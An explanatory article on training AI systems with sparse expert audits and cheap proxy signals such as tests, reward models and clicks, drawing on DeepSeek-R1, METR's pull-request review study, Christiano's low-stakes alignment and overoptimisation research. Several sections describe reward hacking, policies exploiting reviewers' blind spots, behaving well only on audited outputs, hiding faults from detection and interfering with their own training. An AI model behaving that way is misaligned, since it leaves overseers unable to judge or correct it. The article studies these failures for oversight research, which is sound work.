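# Slow accurate human oversight and fast proxy signals in AI training

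## What are slow oversight and fast signals, and why does training use both?

Developers train many AI systems through reinforcement learning. The system produces an output, such as an answer, a summary or a piece of code. A person or a program scores it, and the training process adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This requires an enormous number of scores. People most trust scores from experts who take their time, like an engineer reading through a proposed change to a program, but experts are expensive and scarce. Training therefore relies mostly on substitutes that arrive immediately and cost almost nothing, such as automated tests, another model's grades and users' clicks.

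The *policy* is the model in training, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. An *audit* is a careful evaluation of one output by a slow process that people trust, usually expert review, and the *audit rate* is the fraction of outputs that are audited. A *fast signal* is a score available immediately and with little effort for every output. When training optimises a fast signal in place of the quality people want, the signal is a *proxy*. The reason to keep auditing is that a proxy can keep rising while the quality falls.

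### The training loop

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes its model for mathematical and programming problems, gives enough detail to follow the loop with numbers. At each step of the first training run the program draws 32 questions, and the policy writes 16 answers to each. Every answer receives a reward. The program then turns each reward into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

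advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the other 12 receive 0, the mean reward is 0.25. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. The update changes the policy's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. To prevent abrupt changes, a clipping rule limits how much the training objective can gain from changing any answer's probability in one update, and a penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of itself.

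The formula reflects an answer's quality only through its reward. If all 16 answers get the same reward, the differences are zero and the question contributes nothing to training, even if some answers are much better than others. If a bad answer gets a higher reward than a good one, the update makes the bad answer more likely.

The run lasted 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million scores. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so a model can learn a great deal from large numbers of fast scores. People could not have supplied that many, because at one minute per answer, with no breaks, scoring the answers would have taken about 44 working years.

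### Where the scores come from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with a labeller comparing two responses to the same prompt and picking the better one. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF uses choices because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used non-experts' choices between short clips of behaviour to train simulated robots to move and agents to play Atari games. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

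A *reward model*, trained on human or expert judgements to score new outputs in their place, fills in the other 99%. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) built a research programme on learning a reward function from users' feedback and then training a policy on it. In the usual version, the reward model gives each response a numerical score. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first response to the second is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the first score minus the second. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made, and the model can then score any number of new responses. These scores only estimate people's preferences, and Lambert calls the preference data itself a proxy, since nobody can write human values down as a formula. Developers sometimes also use a model's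 judgements instead of people's. For the reward model that graded helpfulness in *DeepSeek-R1*, another language model compared the responses. It judged each pair four times, and the team kept 66,000 pairs in which the average preference was clear.

A *verifier* is an automated check that accepts or rejects an output. For a mathematics problem with a known result, the policy must put its final answer in a set place, and a simple rule compares it with the answer key. For a programming problem, the verifier runs the code against prepared test cases. DeepSeek's team used checks of this sort, plus an equally weighted reward for correct formatting. The team did not use reward models on reasoning tasks because it had found them open to *reward hacking*, in which a policy gains proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended task, and because retraining them would have taken more computing.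 General requests have no answer key, so the team used reward models for them, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

### A coding agent, its tests and its maintainer

A coding agent is an AI system that receives the description of a bug in a software project and edits the code to fix it. It submits the edit as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody must approve before it joins the project's main code. The fast signal here comes from unit tests, small programs that run parts of the code and compare the results with expected values, which score the change within minutes. The audit is the later review by a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, who reads the change and decides whether to merge it.

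Slow oversight and fast signals often disagree. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 pull requests by AI agents, most of which had passed the tests of a popular benchmark built from real bug reports. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a machine had written each change. Even after correcting for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the agents' test-passing changes. Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, others broke code elsewhere, and others did not fix the bug. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) found the same pattern on 18 tasks from two large projects, where agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could use without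 changes.

These agents date from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, without the back-and-forth a human contributor gets. METR does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review. The gap matters for training because the loop described above rewards an *accepted error*, a change that passes the tests but fails the intended task, as much as a sound fix.

Tests can also reject valid work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests can reject a different solution that works equally well. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at rejected changes for 27 bugs and found only one bug where the tests had rejected valid work.

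### Cost, latency and accuracy

People who call oversight "slow and accurate" are combining three properties that often don't go together. These are the effort a judgement takes, mainly the expert's hours; its *latency*, the time between an output and the arrival of its audit or true outcome; and its accuracy. A maintainer may need only twenty minutes to read a change that has sat in her queue for a week. Recording whether the same change causes a failure in use takes almost no effort, but the answer may take a year to arrive.

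A labeller may need only minutes to compare two responses, but commercial preference data can take weeks to arrive. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers the data in weekly batches over about six weeks. Buyers of mathematics or coding labels must also book weeks ahead, because vendors schedule their workers much as laboratories schedule their computers. Teams often discard much of the early batches because the quality is poor.

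An expert audit is the best verdict available, but it is noisy too. METR mixed 47 human-written changes into the set the maintainers reviewed, all of which the projects had merged in the past. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. They rated around 85% of the human changes at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement concerned finishing touches. Because maintainers reject some human work that was good enough to merge, METR reports the agents' results as a share of the human rate, which turns a raw acceptance rate of 34% into 50%.

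Cost and latency limit oversight in different ways, and more money helps only with cost. Cost limits *throughput*, the number of audits a given budget can buy. A developer who needs more throughput can hire more reviewers or find a way for each reviewer to work faster. Neither shortens the wait for an outcome that takes a year to observe, and adding reviewers doesn't help if each verdict must pass through a queue or a committee.

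Slow review causes two problems. An agent gets less done if it must wait for a review meant to stop dangerous actions. When the review supplies training scores, the developer must either wait for them or keep training and receive scores for the outputs of an older version of the policy. DeepSeek's run generated its answers in 650 batches of 8,192, each enough for 16 updates. Waiting one day for each batch's scores would have taken nearly two years in total, even with unlimited reviewers. Whether outdated scores are a problem depends partly on the stakes. A late correction may be good enough where no single output can do much harm before it is audited.

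Developers also can't stockpile audits in advance. *Efficient feedback*, an essay on the explanatory site Arbital, contrasts this with image classification, where one labelled collection of pictures can train any number of models. Feedback on a model's answers is specific to that model. A new model writes different answers, as does the same model after more training, and somebody must judge those too. Developers therefore want *on-policy* data, which comes from the current version of the policy (the model being trained). Lambert notes that practitioners use the term loosely for data from the current family of models, which is about as close as a six-week delivery schedule allows.

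Human review is also short of throughput outside AI training. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026 at a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to use AI tools to double their output of merged pull requests. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90%. The company reached its target after ten months, by which time each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Within months of the order, automated review covered more pull requests than human review, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment.

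A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully. But reviewers with twice the load and no more hours can keep up by trading accuracy for speed, and the result will still be called "human review". The company's records show no sign of harm so far, since the rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat. But those rates don't measure how many slower flaws went in, the kind that a maintainer would object to and a user would not notice for years. He and his colleagues also treat the firm as an unusually favourable case, because it gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools.

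### What a budget buys

Suppose a training run for the coding agent produces 100,000 pull requests, and an expert needs two hours to review each one properly. Reviewing them all would take 200,000 hours, or 100 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year, which few developers would pay for. Auditing 1% of them would take 2,000 hours for 1,000 reviews, or one person working for a year, which any serious laboratory could manage. Working at the same rate on DeepSeek's 5.3 million answers, that person would review about one in 5,300 in a year.

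A thousand randomly chosen audits would be enough to estimate the share of acceptable changes in the whole run to within about three percentage points. But they would leave 99,000 changes without a verdict, and the training loop needs a score for each output, so fast signals supply the missing scores.

Researchers call the general study of this difficulty scalable oversight, which covers two different problems. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills. At the extreme, no human could judge the output however long she studied it. The maintainer with a difficult pull request has the other problem, which is a shortage of time. Given two days, the agent's working notes and the surrounding code, she could find out what the change does and whether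 it hides a security hole. She could also tell how good the fix is without knowing the best possible one. But she doesn't have two days for each of several thousand changes.

For most training, the maintainer's problem is the central one, because a developer has to spread the review budget over many outputs and each gets only a tiny fraction of it. As outputs become subtler, they become impossible to check in two hours long before they become impossible to check at all. The distinction blurs when finding a flaw would take more than the project's entire budget, since that flaw is, in practice, beyond human judgement. Short of that, the developer can still get trusted verdicts on a few outputs, which isn't possible when nobody can judge them.

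### The problem as researchers posed it in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave this problem its standard form. The designer knows the right objective, or can at least consult a person about any given case, but it is impractical to do this often. The paper distinguishes this from the case where the designer has written down the wrong objective. In its example, the owners of an office-cleaning robot want to maximise how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours, but all they can measure frequently is whether the user seems happy on walking in or whether any dirt is visible. The paper suggests combining a limited number of evaluations of the true objective with frequent evaluations of an imperfect proxy.

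Amodei and colleagues proposed a framework for this called *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, and they credit much of it to an informal essay by their co-author Paul Christiano. The agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of its episodes (complete attempts at the task), but it is judged on its performance in all of them. In one version, the agent sees the reward on randomly chosen episodes. In the version that interested Amodei and colleagues more, the agent can ask to see the reward where it would be most informative, but must limit its requests.

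Much of the work is then finding proxies that predict the true reward and learning when they are reliable. The robot might discover that the answer to "is the room clean?" is a good predictor of what the detailed inspection will find, and later that checking for visible dirt is quicker but less accurate. The paper presents honesty as a benefit of this arrangement. If a robot sweeps a mess under the rug, the proxy no longer predicts the true reward, so an agent that depends on that prediction should avoid hiding messes. The argument is attractive, but it assumes that the detailed inspection includes looking under the rug.

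Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments on the idea but reported none. The simplest was to reveal the reward on a random 10% of episodes in an elementary control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and test whether the agent learned nearly as quickly as when it saw every reward. A harder one used Atari games, with the on-screen score as the fast proxy signal and possibly an agent that could alter the display without altering the real score. The baseline for all such methods was to ignore every episode without a true reward and apply an ordinary algorithm to the rest. They expected this to learn very slowly, but it uses no proxy, so the agent could game only the process that supplies the true reward.

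## When can delayed audits steer training on their own?

A policy trained on audits alone learns slowly and corrects its mistakes late. It keeps acting while reviewers work, so it may repeat an error thousands of times before it receives the first verdict on that error. Paul Christiano has argued that this delay does little harm under certain conditions. He calls the problem of training a system under those conditions *low-stakes alignment*.

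### The low-stakes argument

A situation is low-stakes, in Christiano's sense, if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions and care instead about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Spam filtering comes close, since one lost email rarely matters but a year of lost email does. Controlling a power station is not low-stakes, because a few bad decisions could do serious harm.

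Training then runs in a cycle. The policy works for a while, and the developer sends a random sample of its outputs for audit. When the verdicts arrive, the developer retrains the policy to make approved outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely, then draws a new sample from the retrained policy. If users start asking for something new, the policy may handle it badly at first, but the new requests turn up in the next sample and the next retraining covers them, so the developer doesn't have to foresee the difficult cases. The harm from a fault is limited to what the policy does before retraining corrects it.

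Suppose a policy takes 10,000 actions a day, 1% of them are wrong, and each cycle of auditing and retraining takes 30 days. The policy makes about 10,000 × 0.01 × 30 = 3,000 errors before the first correction. If each retraining halves the error rate, the following cycles add 1,500 errors, then 750, and so on, and the total never exceeds 6,000. If each error costs $5 to put right, the total cost is at most $30,000, which a business might accept. At $100,000 per error, it could reach up to $600 million. With a three-day cycle, the policy would make about 300 errors before the first correction instead of 3,000.

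Auditing a random sample is enough. If every output has the same 1% chance of an audit, the update from the audited outputs points, on average, in the same direction as an update from auditing everything. But with a hundredth of the verdicts, the random error in the update is about ten times as large, so the developer must take smaller steps or wait for more verdicts.

Christiano states the goal as a formula. Let T be the number of decisions, ρ the most that any one decision can cost, and k the latency, counted in decisions. The developer succeeds if the total value of the policy's decisions falls short of what a well-behaved model would have achieved by no more than roughly

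ρ × k × √T

Dividing by T gives an average shortfall per decision of ρk ÷ √T, which shrinks towards zero as the system runs. Here ρk is the damage the system could do before anyone retrains it. If that damage is large compared with everything at stake, the formula gives no useful guarantee.

Scoring decisions one at a time can be enough because the policy's total shortfall relative to a well-behaved model is the sum of the losses from its individual decisions. If the policy replaces the well-behaved model one decision at a time, starting with the first, each replacement adds a loss equal to the difference in value between the well-behaved choice and the policy's choice, assuming good behaviour afterwards. The developer then needs a learning method that keeps the sum of these losses small.

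Gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a model's parameters, has a guarantee of this kind when the loss function (the measure of error it reduces) is convex, which means roughly that it has a single valley. A neural network's loss has many valleys, so the proof doesn't carry over. Christiano replies that weaknesses in gradient descent hold back good and bad models alike, and that a policy should still do about as well as the best model that training can find. He considers this argument heuristic and says he would change his mind if experiments contradicted it. He also doesn't expect real deployments to be low-stakes throughout, but he assumes they are so that he can study how to find a good training objective separately from how to build a system that must never fail badly.

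### What the sample and the audits must be like

The argument holds only if the audited sample represents everything the policy does. If maintainers choose which of a coding agent's changes to review, they may pick the short and readable ones, and the agent will learn to write good short changes. The problem is worse if the policy can tell which outputs will be audited, because training can then produce good behaviour on those outputs and leave the rest unchanged. Drawing the sample after the policy has acted removes the most obvious clues about what will be audited.

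Audits must also be right on average. Reviewers' random mistakes slow learning but tend to cancel out over many verdicts. METR's maintainers were inconsistent, but their verdicts could still train an agent if their disagreements were random. If reviewers keep making the same mistake, every round of retraining pushes the policy further towards it.

Christiano gives the example of a person who wants an AI system to protect a computer network and rewards it whenever no attack seems to have happened. The system can earn the reward by disabling whatever would have revealed an attack. He also points out that a reviewer can't tell whether an AI-generated painting is original without knowing which other paintings the system drew on. In both cases, spending more time on the output wouldn't help, because the reviewer lacks information the system has.

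In an online discussion of Christiano's ideas on designing rewards, one reader pointed out that a policy can exploit flaws in a reviewer's judgement without trying to deceive anyone. Training favours any reasoning that earns a high score, even reasoning about an unrelated subject that happens to trigger such a flaw. Another participant answered that training changes a model gradually, so reviewers could inspect earlier versions and catch the problem as it developed. The first reader doubted that future training methods would always be so gradual. Careful review therefore has to withstand optimisation even when no proxy is used. Slow, well-informed reviewers are harder to exploit than a test suite, but they can still be exploited.

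### Regret when feedback is late

The mathematics of learning from late feedback began with simpler problems than training a language model. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, use the example of a website that must keep choosing advertisements before it knows whether users clicked on the earlier ones. They measure the cost of learning by *regret*, the reward that the best fixed strategy would have earned, judged in hindsight, minus the reward the learner actually earned:

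regret after n decisions = reward of the best fixed strategy − reward earned

If users click on one advertisement 5% of the time and another 3% of the time, showing the worse one 1,000 times results in an expected regret of 20 clicks. A learner succeeds in the long run if its average regret per decision falls to zero.

The effect of delay depends on the environment. In a random (or "stochastic") environment, each outcome is an independent draw from a distribution that never changes. Their method for this case stores the results for each option in a queue, and an ordinary learning algorithm takes results from the queues as it needs them. The order doesn't matter, because an old result is as informative as a new one. When the queue for the option it wants is empty, the program keeps choosing that option until a result arrives. The expected regret is at most

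regret without delay + the sum over options of (gap × most results outstanding)

where an option's gap is how much worse it is, on average, than the best one. In the advertising example the gap is 0.02 clicks per view. If the website never waits for more than 5,000 results on the worse advertisement, delay adds at most 100 clicks, whether the website runs for a week or for ten years.

An adversarial environment is one where the learner can assume nothing about how outcomes arise, so the guarantee has to hold for the worst possible sequence. Here Joulani and colleagues run several copies of the learning algorithm. After a copy makes a choice, it waits for the result before choosing again, and if every copy is waiting, the program starts a new one. No copy ever experiences a delay, but each sees only a fraction of the results and must learn from those alone. If at most G results are outstanding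 at once, the regret is at most

(G + 1) × f(n ÷ (G + 1))

where f(n) is the limit on one copy's regret over n decisions without delay. Suppose f(n) is √n, n is a million and G is 99. Without delay the limit would be 1,000. With delay it is 100 × √10,000, or 10,000. The limit is ten times as high at any length of run, so the cost of delay keeps growing with the number of decisions.

With the same square-root rule, the adversarial limit grows with the square root of the latency, while the shortfall allowed under Christiano's formula grows in proportion to the latency. With a latency of 30 days, and ignoring constants, his formula falls below the worst possible outcome only after 30², or 900, days, while the adversarial limit does so after about 30. His goal is therefore lenient, and a good learning method might do much better.

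These results don't fully cover AI training. A matching lower limit, which would prove that no method can avoid the multiplied loss, exists only where the learner finds out what every option would have earned. An audit covers only the output that the policy produced, and Joulani and colleagues say they don't know whether their limit is the best possible in such cases. Their model also assumes that feedback eventually arrives for every decision, but a developer who audits 1% of outputs never gets feedback on the other 99%, which adds a separate loss.

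Still, the two environments help show when late audits are enough. A coding agent that receives much the same kinds of bug report each month faces something close to a random environment, so a March verdict on a February change is still useful. A fraud detector faces people who study its mistakes and adapt to them, so old verdicts become less useful.

### Faults that are rare, permanent or short-lived

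A fault must appear in the audited sample before anyone can correct it. If a fault affects a fraction p of outputs, the chance that n random audits include at least one example is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 300 audits, the chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1% of actions is about 95%, but for a fault in 0.01% of actions it is about 3%. At 10,000 actions a day, the rarer fault still occurs about 30 times in a 30-day cycle, and the audits will probably miss all of them. Raising the chance of seeing it to 95% takes about 30,000 audits per cycle. At two hours each, that is 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of one person's work.

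The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise the fault when they see it. If they notice it only half the time, the chance that 300 audits reveal a 1% fault drops from 95% to about 78%. Even if they notice it every time, 300 audits contain on average only three examples of a 1% fault, which is not much to retrain on.

This matters little if rare faults are also mild. But a fault that occurs once in 10,000 actions and costs $1 million each time does more total damage than one that occurs once in 100 and costs $100. Christiano suggests training more often on high-stakes decisions and scaling down their rewards to keep their overall weight correct. A reader objected that this requires the developer to already know which decisions are high-stakes. Christiano says nobody really knows how to handle decisions that are both very rare and very important, and he expects fundamental limits on how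 well any method can do.

The argument fails for irreversible actions, even ones that are easy to spot, because retraining changes only what the policy does next. Maintainers can reverse a faulty change to a program, but they can't take back customer records that the agent has published. A policy that could interfere with its own training would be worse, because later corrections might never happen. Christiano's definition of low stakes explicitly rules out systems that can quickly corrupt their training or seize resources.

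One remedy is to hold irreversible actions until somebody has reviewed them. If 0.5% of 10,000 daily actions are irreversible, reviewers must check 50 a day, which would occupy about a dozen people full-time at two hours each. Reviewers would also need a reliable way to recognise such actions in advance, and some harm becomes irreversible only when actions combine. Christiano warns that a society could deteriorate through thousands of individually unimportant changes if people couldn't understand what the AI systems making them were doing. Reviewers would have no reason to reverse any one of these changes, even if it were reversible.

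Delayed audits also fail when behaviour changes faster than the verdicts return. A policy trained only on audits stays fixed between retrainings, even though its inputs may change. Suppose attackers find a new trick every 30 days that makes 1% of actions go wrong, and each correction also takes 30 days. The developer then fixes each trick just as the attackers abandon it, and the policy makes about 100 errors a day indefinitely. More audits wouldn't help, but correcting each trick in three days would cut the errors it causes from 3,000 to 300. Joulani and colleagues recount how earlier theorists used a similar construction to prove the lower limit mentioned above. In that construction, the rewards change once per delay period, so the learner is always one period behind.

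The policy itself can change between audits if the developer keeps training it with a fast signal. After 30 days of daily updates, the verdicts describe a policy 30 versions old. They can still show that an old answer was bad, but not that yesterday's update introduced a fault.

### Can sparse audits compete with ordinary reinforcement learning?

Even a safe method may go unused if it costs much more than its rivals. Christiano has said he aims for an overhead of about 10% with his proposal for supervising advanced AI, in which people use copies of a model to help judge its successor. When a reader asked why an expensive judge wouldn't make such a method uncompetitive, he replied that it depends on how often the developer consults the judge. If judging an output costs ten times as much as producing it, the developer must judge fewer than one output in ten.

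If judging an output costs ten times as much as producing it, judging one in ten doubles the total cost. Keeping the overhead to 10% means judging one in a hundred. The cost ratio is far higher with human experts. If a coding agent can write a change for $1 and a two-hour review costs $200, a 10% overhead pays for one audit per 2,000 changes. A run of 100,000 changes would then get 50 audits, which have only about a 40% chance of catching any instance of a fault that occurs in 1% of changes.

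The main dispute is whether a policy can learn enough from so few verdicts. Christiano hopes it can, because he thinks most of what a policy has to learn is how its environment works, which it can learn without being judged. For example, a coding agent can find out what a command does by running it, and needs a maintainer only to learn which changes people want. Christiano also argued that even a tenfold slowdown might be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning altogether.

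The reader objected that a policy with a simple reward function can learn to predict its reward accurately and then search many possible actions for the best one, whereas a careful human judge is much harder to predict. The policy would have to devote part of its capacity to modelling the judge, which would leave less for the search, and it could test fewer actions because each test would take more computation. The reader also asked why Christiano needed reinforcement learning at all if his judge could demonstrate good answers for the policy to imitate. Another reader thought that a few evaluations don't contain enough information to identify what people want, so something more would be needed even in principle.

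A rough count supports that last objection. A verdict of "accept" or "reject" carries at most one bit of information, so 1,000 audits carry at most 1,000 bits, while the 5.3 million scores in DeepSeek's run could carry several million. But a model that has already learned from vast amounts of text may need much less information, because it can often produce both good and bad answers and only has to learn from the audits which to prefer. Christiano has called it "a big open question" whether judging only a minority of attempts is enough.

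Experiments on related problems give his side some support. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues learned a reward function from a small number of human annotations and used it to train a simulated robotic arm. The arm performed nearly as well as one trained on the true rewards. But the training data came from a fixed log of past behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a policy keeps producing new kinds of output that nobody has judged.

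*Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Huang, 2025) presents a method for tasks where almost every step receives a reward of zero. The method learns from those steps as well as from the few with nonzero rewards. This kind of sparsity is easier to handle than missing audits, because a step with zero reward has still been judged, while an unaudited output has not. Both methods also use the few rewards they have to estimate the missing ones. Once training optimises those estimates, the developer is no longer training on audits alone and is relying on a proxy again.

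## Why does a fast signal that agrees with careful judgement stop agreeing under training?

Before training on a fast signal, a sensible developer checks that its scores mostly agree with expert verdicts on a few hundred outputs that have already been audited. This test is worth doing, but it covers only the outputs that the policy produces before training. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more common, both those that are good and those that the signal overrates. As the overrated outputs become more common, the signal can stop agreeing with the experts even if the signal itself never changes.

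### Agreement depends on which outputs occur

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of many human drivers. The true goal was to reduce total commute time, and the proxy was average speed. Under a "base policy" that imitates ordinary human driving, average speed is a sensible proxy because faster traffic goes with shorter commutes. Once reinforcement learning optimised average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the base policy. The same pattern appeared in the paper's simulations of pandemic control and blood-sugar regulation, and in RLHF.

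Under one definition, reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour, but optimising the proxy produces less true reward than the base policy earned. A proxy can meet the first condition and still be very wrong about behaviour the base policy rarely produces. A developer's tests will rarely cover that behaviour either.

Suppose a proxy measures quality perfectly for 999 outputs in every 1,000, and quality in these outputs follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The remaining output uses a trick that earns a proxy score of +5, although its quality is −5. The correlation between proxy and quality is still about 0.95, and a test on 300 outputs has a 74% chance of including no tricks. Now suppose we generate n outputs and keep the one with the highest proxy score, a method called *best-of-n selection*.

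| Outputs to choose from | Chance that they include a trick | Average quality of the chosen output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.0 |

The proxy helps when the developer is choosing from 100 outputs, but with 1,000, picking one at random would work better. Reinforcement learning can reach the same result gradually, because each trick that appears in an output gets a high reward and becomes more likely to appear again.

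Ordinary noise does less harm. If the proxy equals quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves centred on 0, then

expected quality = proxy score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

With equal variances, an output that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, half its score. A higher score still means higher expected quality, so more selection keeps helping.

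Whether a fast signal keeps agreeing with careful judgement under training depends on how often extreme errors occur. "Goodhart's law" is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes when it applies most strongly. Optimisation remains useful if very high quality is more common than very large errors in the signal. As large errors become relatively more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. A correlation coefficient contains little information about these extremes because it summarises the whole range of outputs.

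### How far optimisation can go

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge quality throughout many training runs would have been too expensive, so they instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and defined its score as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

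To measure how far optimisation had moved the policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy:

KL = average of ln(probability under the new policy ÷ probability under the starting policy)

The KL divergence is an average over outputs that the new policy produces. It is 0 if the policy has not changed. If every output the new policy produces is 55 times as probable as it was under the old policy, the KL divergence is ln 55, or about 4. For best-of-n selection, it is ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n.

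Gao and colleagues define d as the square root of the KL divergence. They found that the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast over-optimisation eats into the gain.

For best-of-n selection with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.75 at d = 1, peaks at 1.0 at d = 2, returns to 0.75 at d = 3 and falls to zero at d = 4. Beyond that, the selected output is worse than an unselected one. The gain peaks when n is about 150 outputs and falls to zero when n is about 24 million. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at about d = 2.7 and falls to zero at about d = 7.4.

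The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who watches only that score has no reason to stop. The two values of d are not comparable. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, because a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More preference data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep a policy close to its starting point, but this did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend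 on their training settings.

The fall in agreement is attributed mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length. Training then pushes the policy towards answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps.

The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they checked it up to 60,000. The curve's exact shape is less certain in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The formula fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in d.

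The gold model is the main weakness of the original experiment. It came from the same family of language models as the proxies, so it may share mistakes with them that human judges would not make. The curves also don't measure any gap between the gold score and what people want. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

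A developer would like to know before training how far she can safely go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, link the answer to the number of comparisons behind the proxy, M. In their theory the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, moving the policy further brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the data therefore adds only about 0.7 to the useful KL divergence. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%.

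The experiments measured how peak quality depends on M, the number of comparisons. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, ln M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57%. The data hardly distinguish the first two forms, but under either one the returns to more data diminish steeply. The experiments used no human judges, and they selected or reweighted existing outputs instead of training a policy. The theory also assumes that the developer chooses all the comparisons in advance, so it doesn't cover comparisons chosen in response to the policy's behaviour.

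### Proxies that leave something out

More data can't repair a proxy that omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of these four amounts, whose squares can add up to at most 100 because attention and screen space are scarce. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Engagement and diversity are hard to measure, and well-being is harder still.

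Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, and that no amount can fall below 0. Utility is 16 and the proxy is 2. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, it reaches a point where all four amounts are 5. Utility is then 20, the highest possible, and the proxy is 10. If the system keeps shifting resources, the proxy reaches its maximum of 14.1 when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are at 0. Utility has then fallen to 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

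Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results about proxies of this kind. If optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because any remaining amount is a resource that could still raise the proxy. Their main theorem concerns how bad this gets. Choose any level of utility, however low. Complete optimisation of the proxy will push utility below that level if

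- changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level; and
- at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition, which can be stated formally in terms of compact sets, holds in many cases where each attribute brings diminishing returns. It is also necessary, because where it fails, an agent can optimise some incomplete proxy forever while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

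A coding agent's tests are an incomplete proxy in this sense because they don't measure the style and conventions that METR's maintainers cared about. But the theorem predicts a loss only where readable code competes with passing tests for something scarce, such as the agent's limited working time. It also concerns the end point of optimisation, and real training runs stop long before that. A developer can't use it to predict when the decline will begin.

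The loss disappears if the agent can hold constant every attribute the proxy omits, because any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility. This is hard to do when nobody has listed those attributes. Changing the proxy as the world changes can also restore the gains, under further assumptions.

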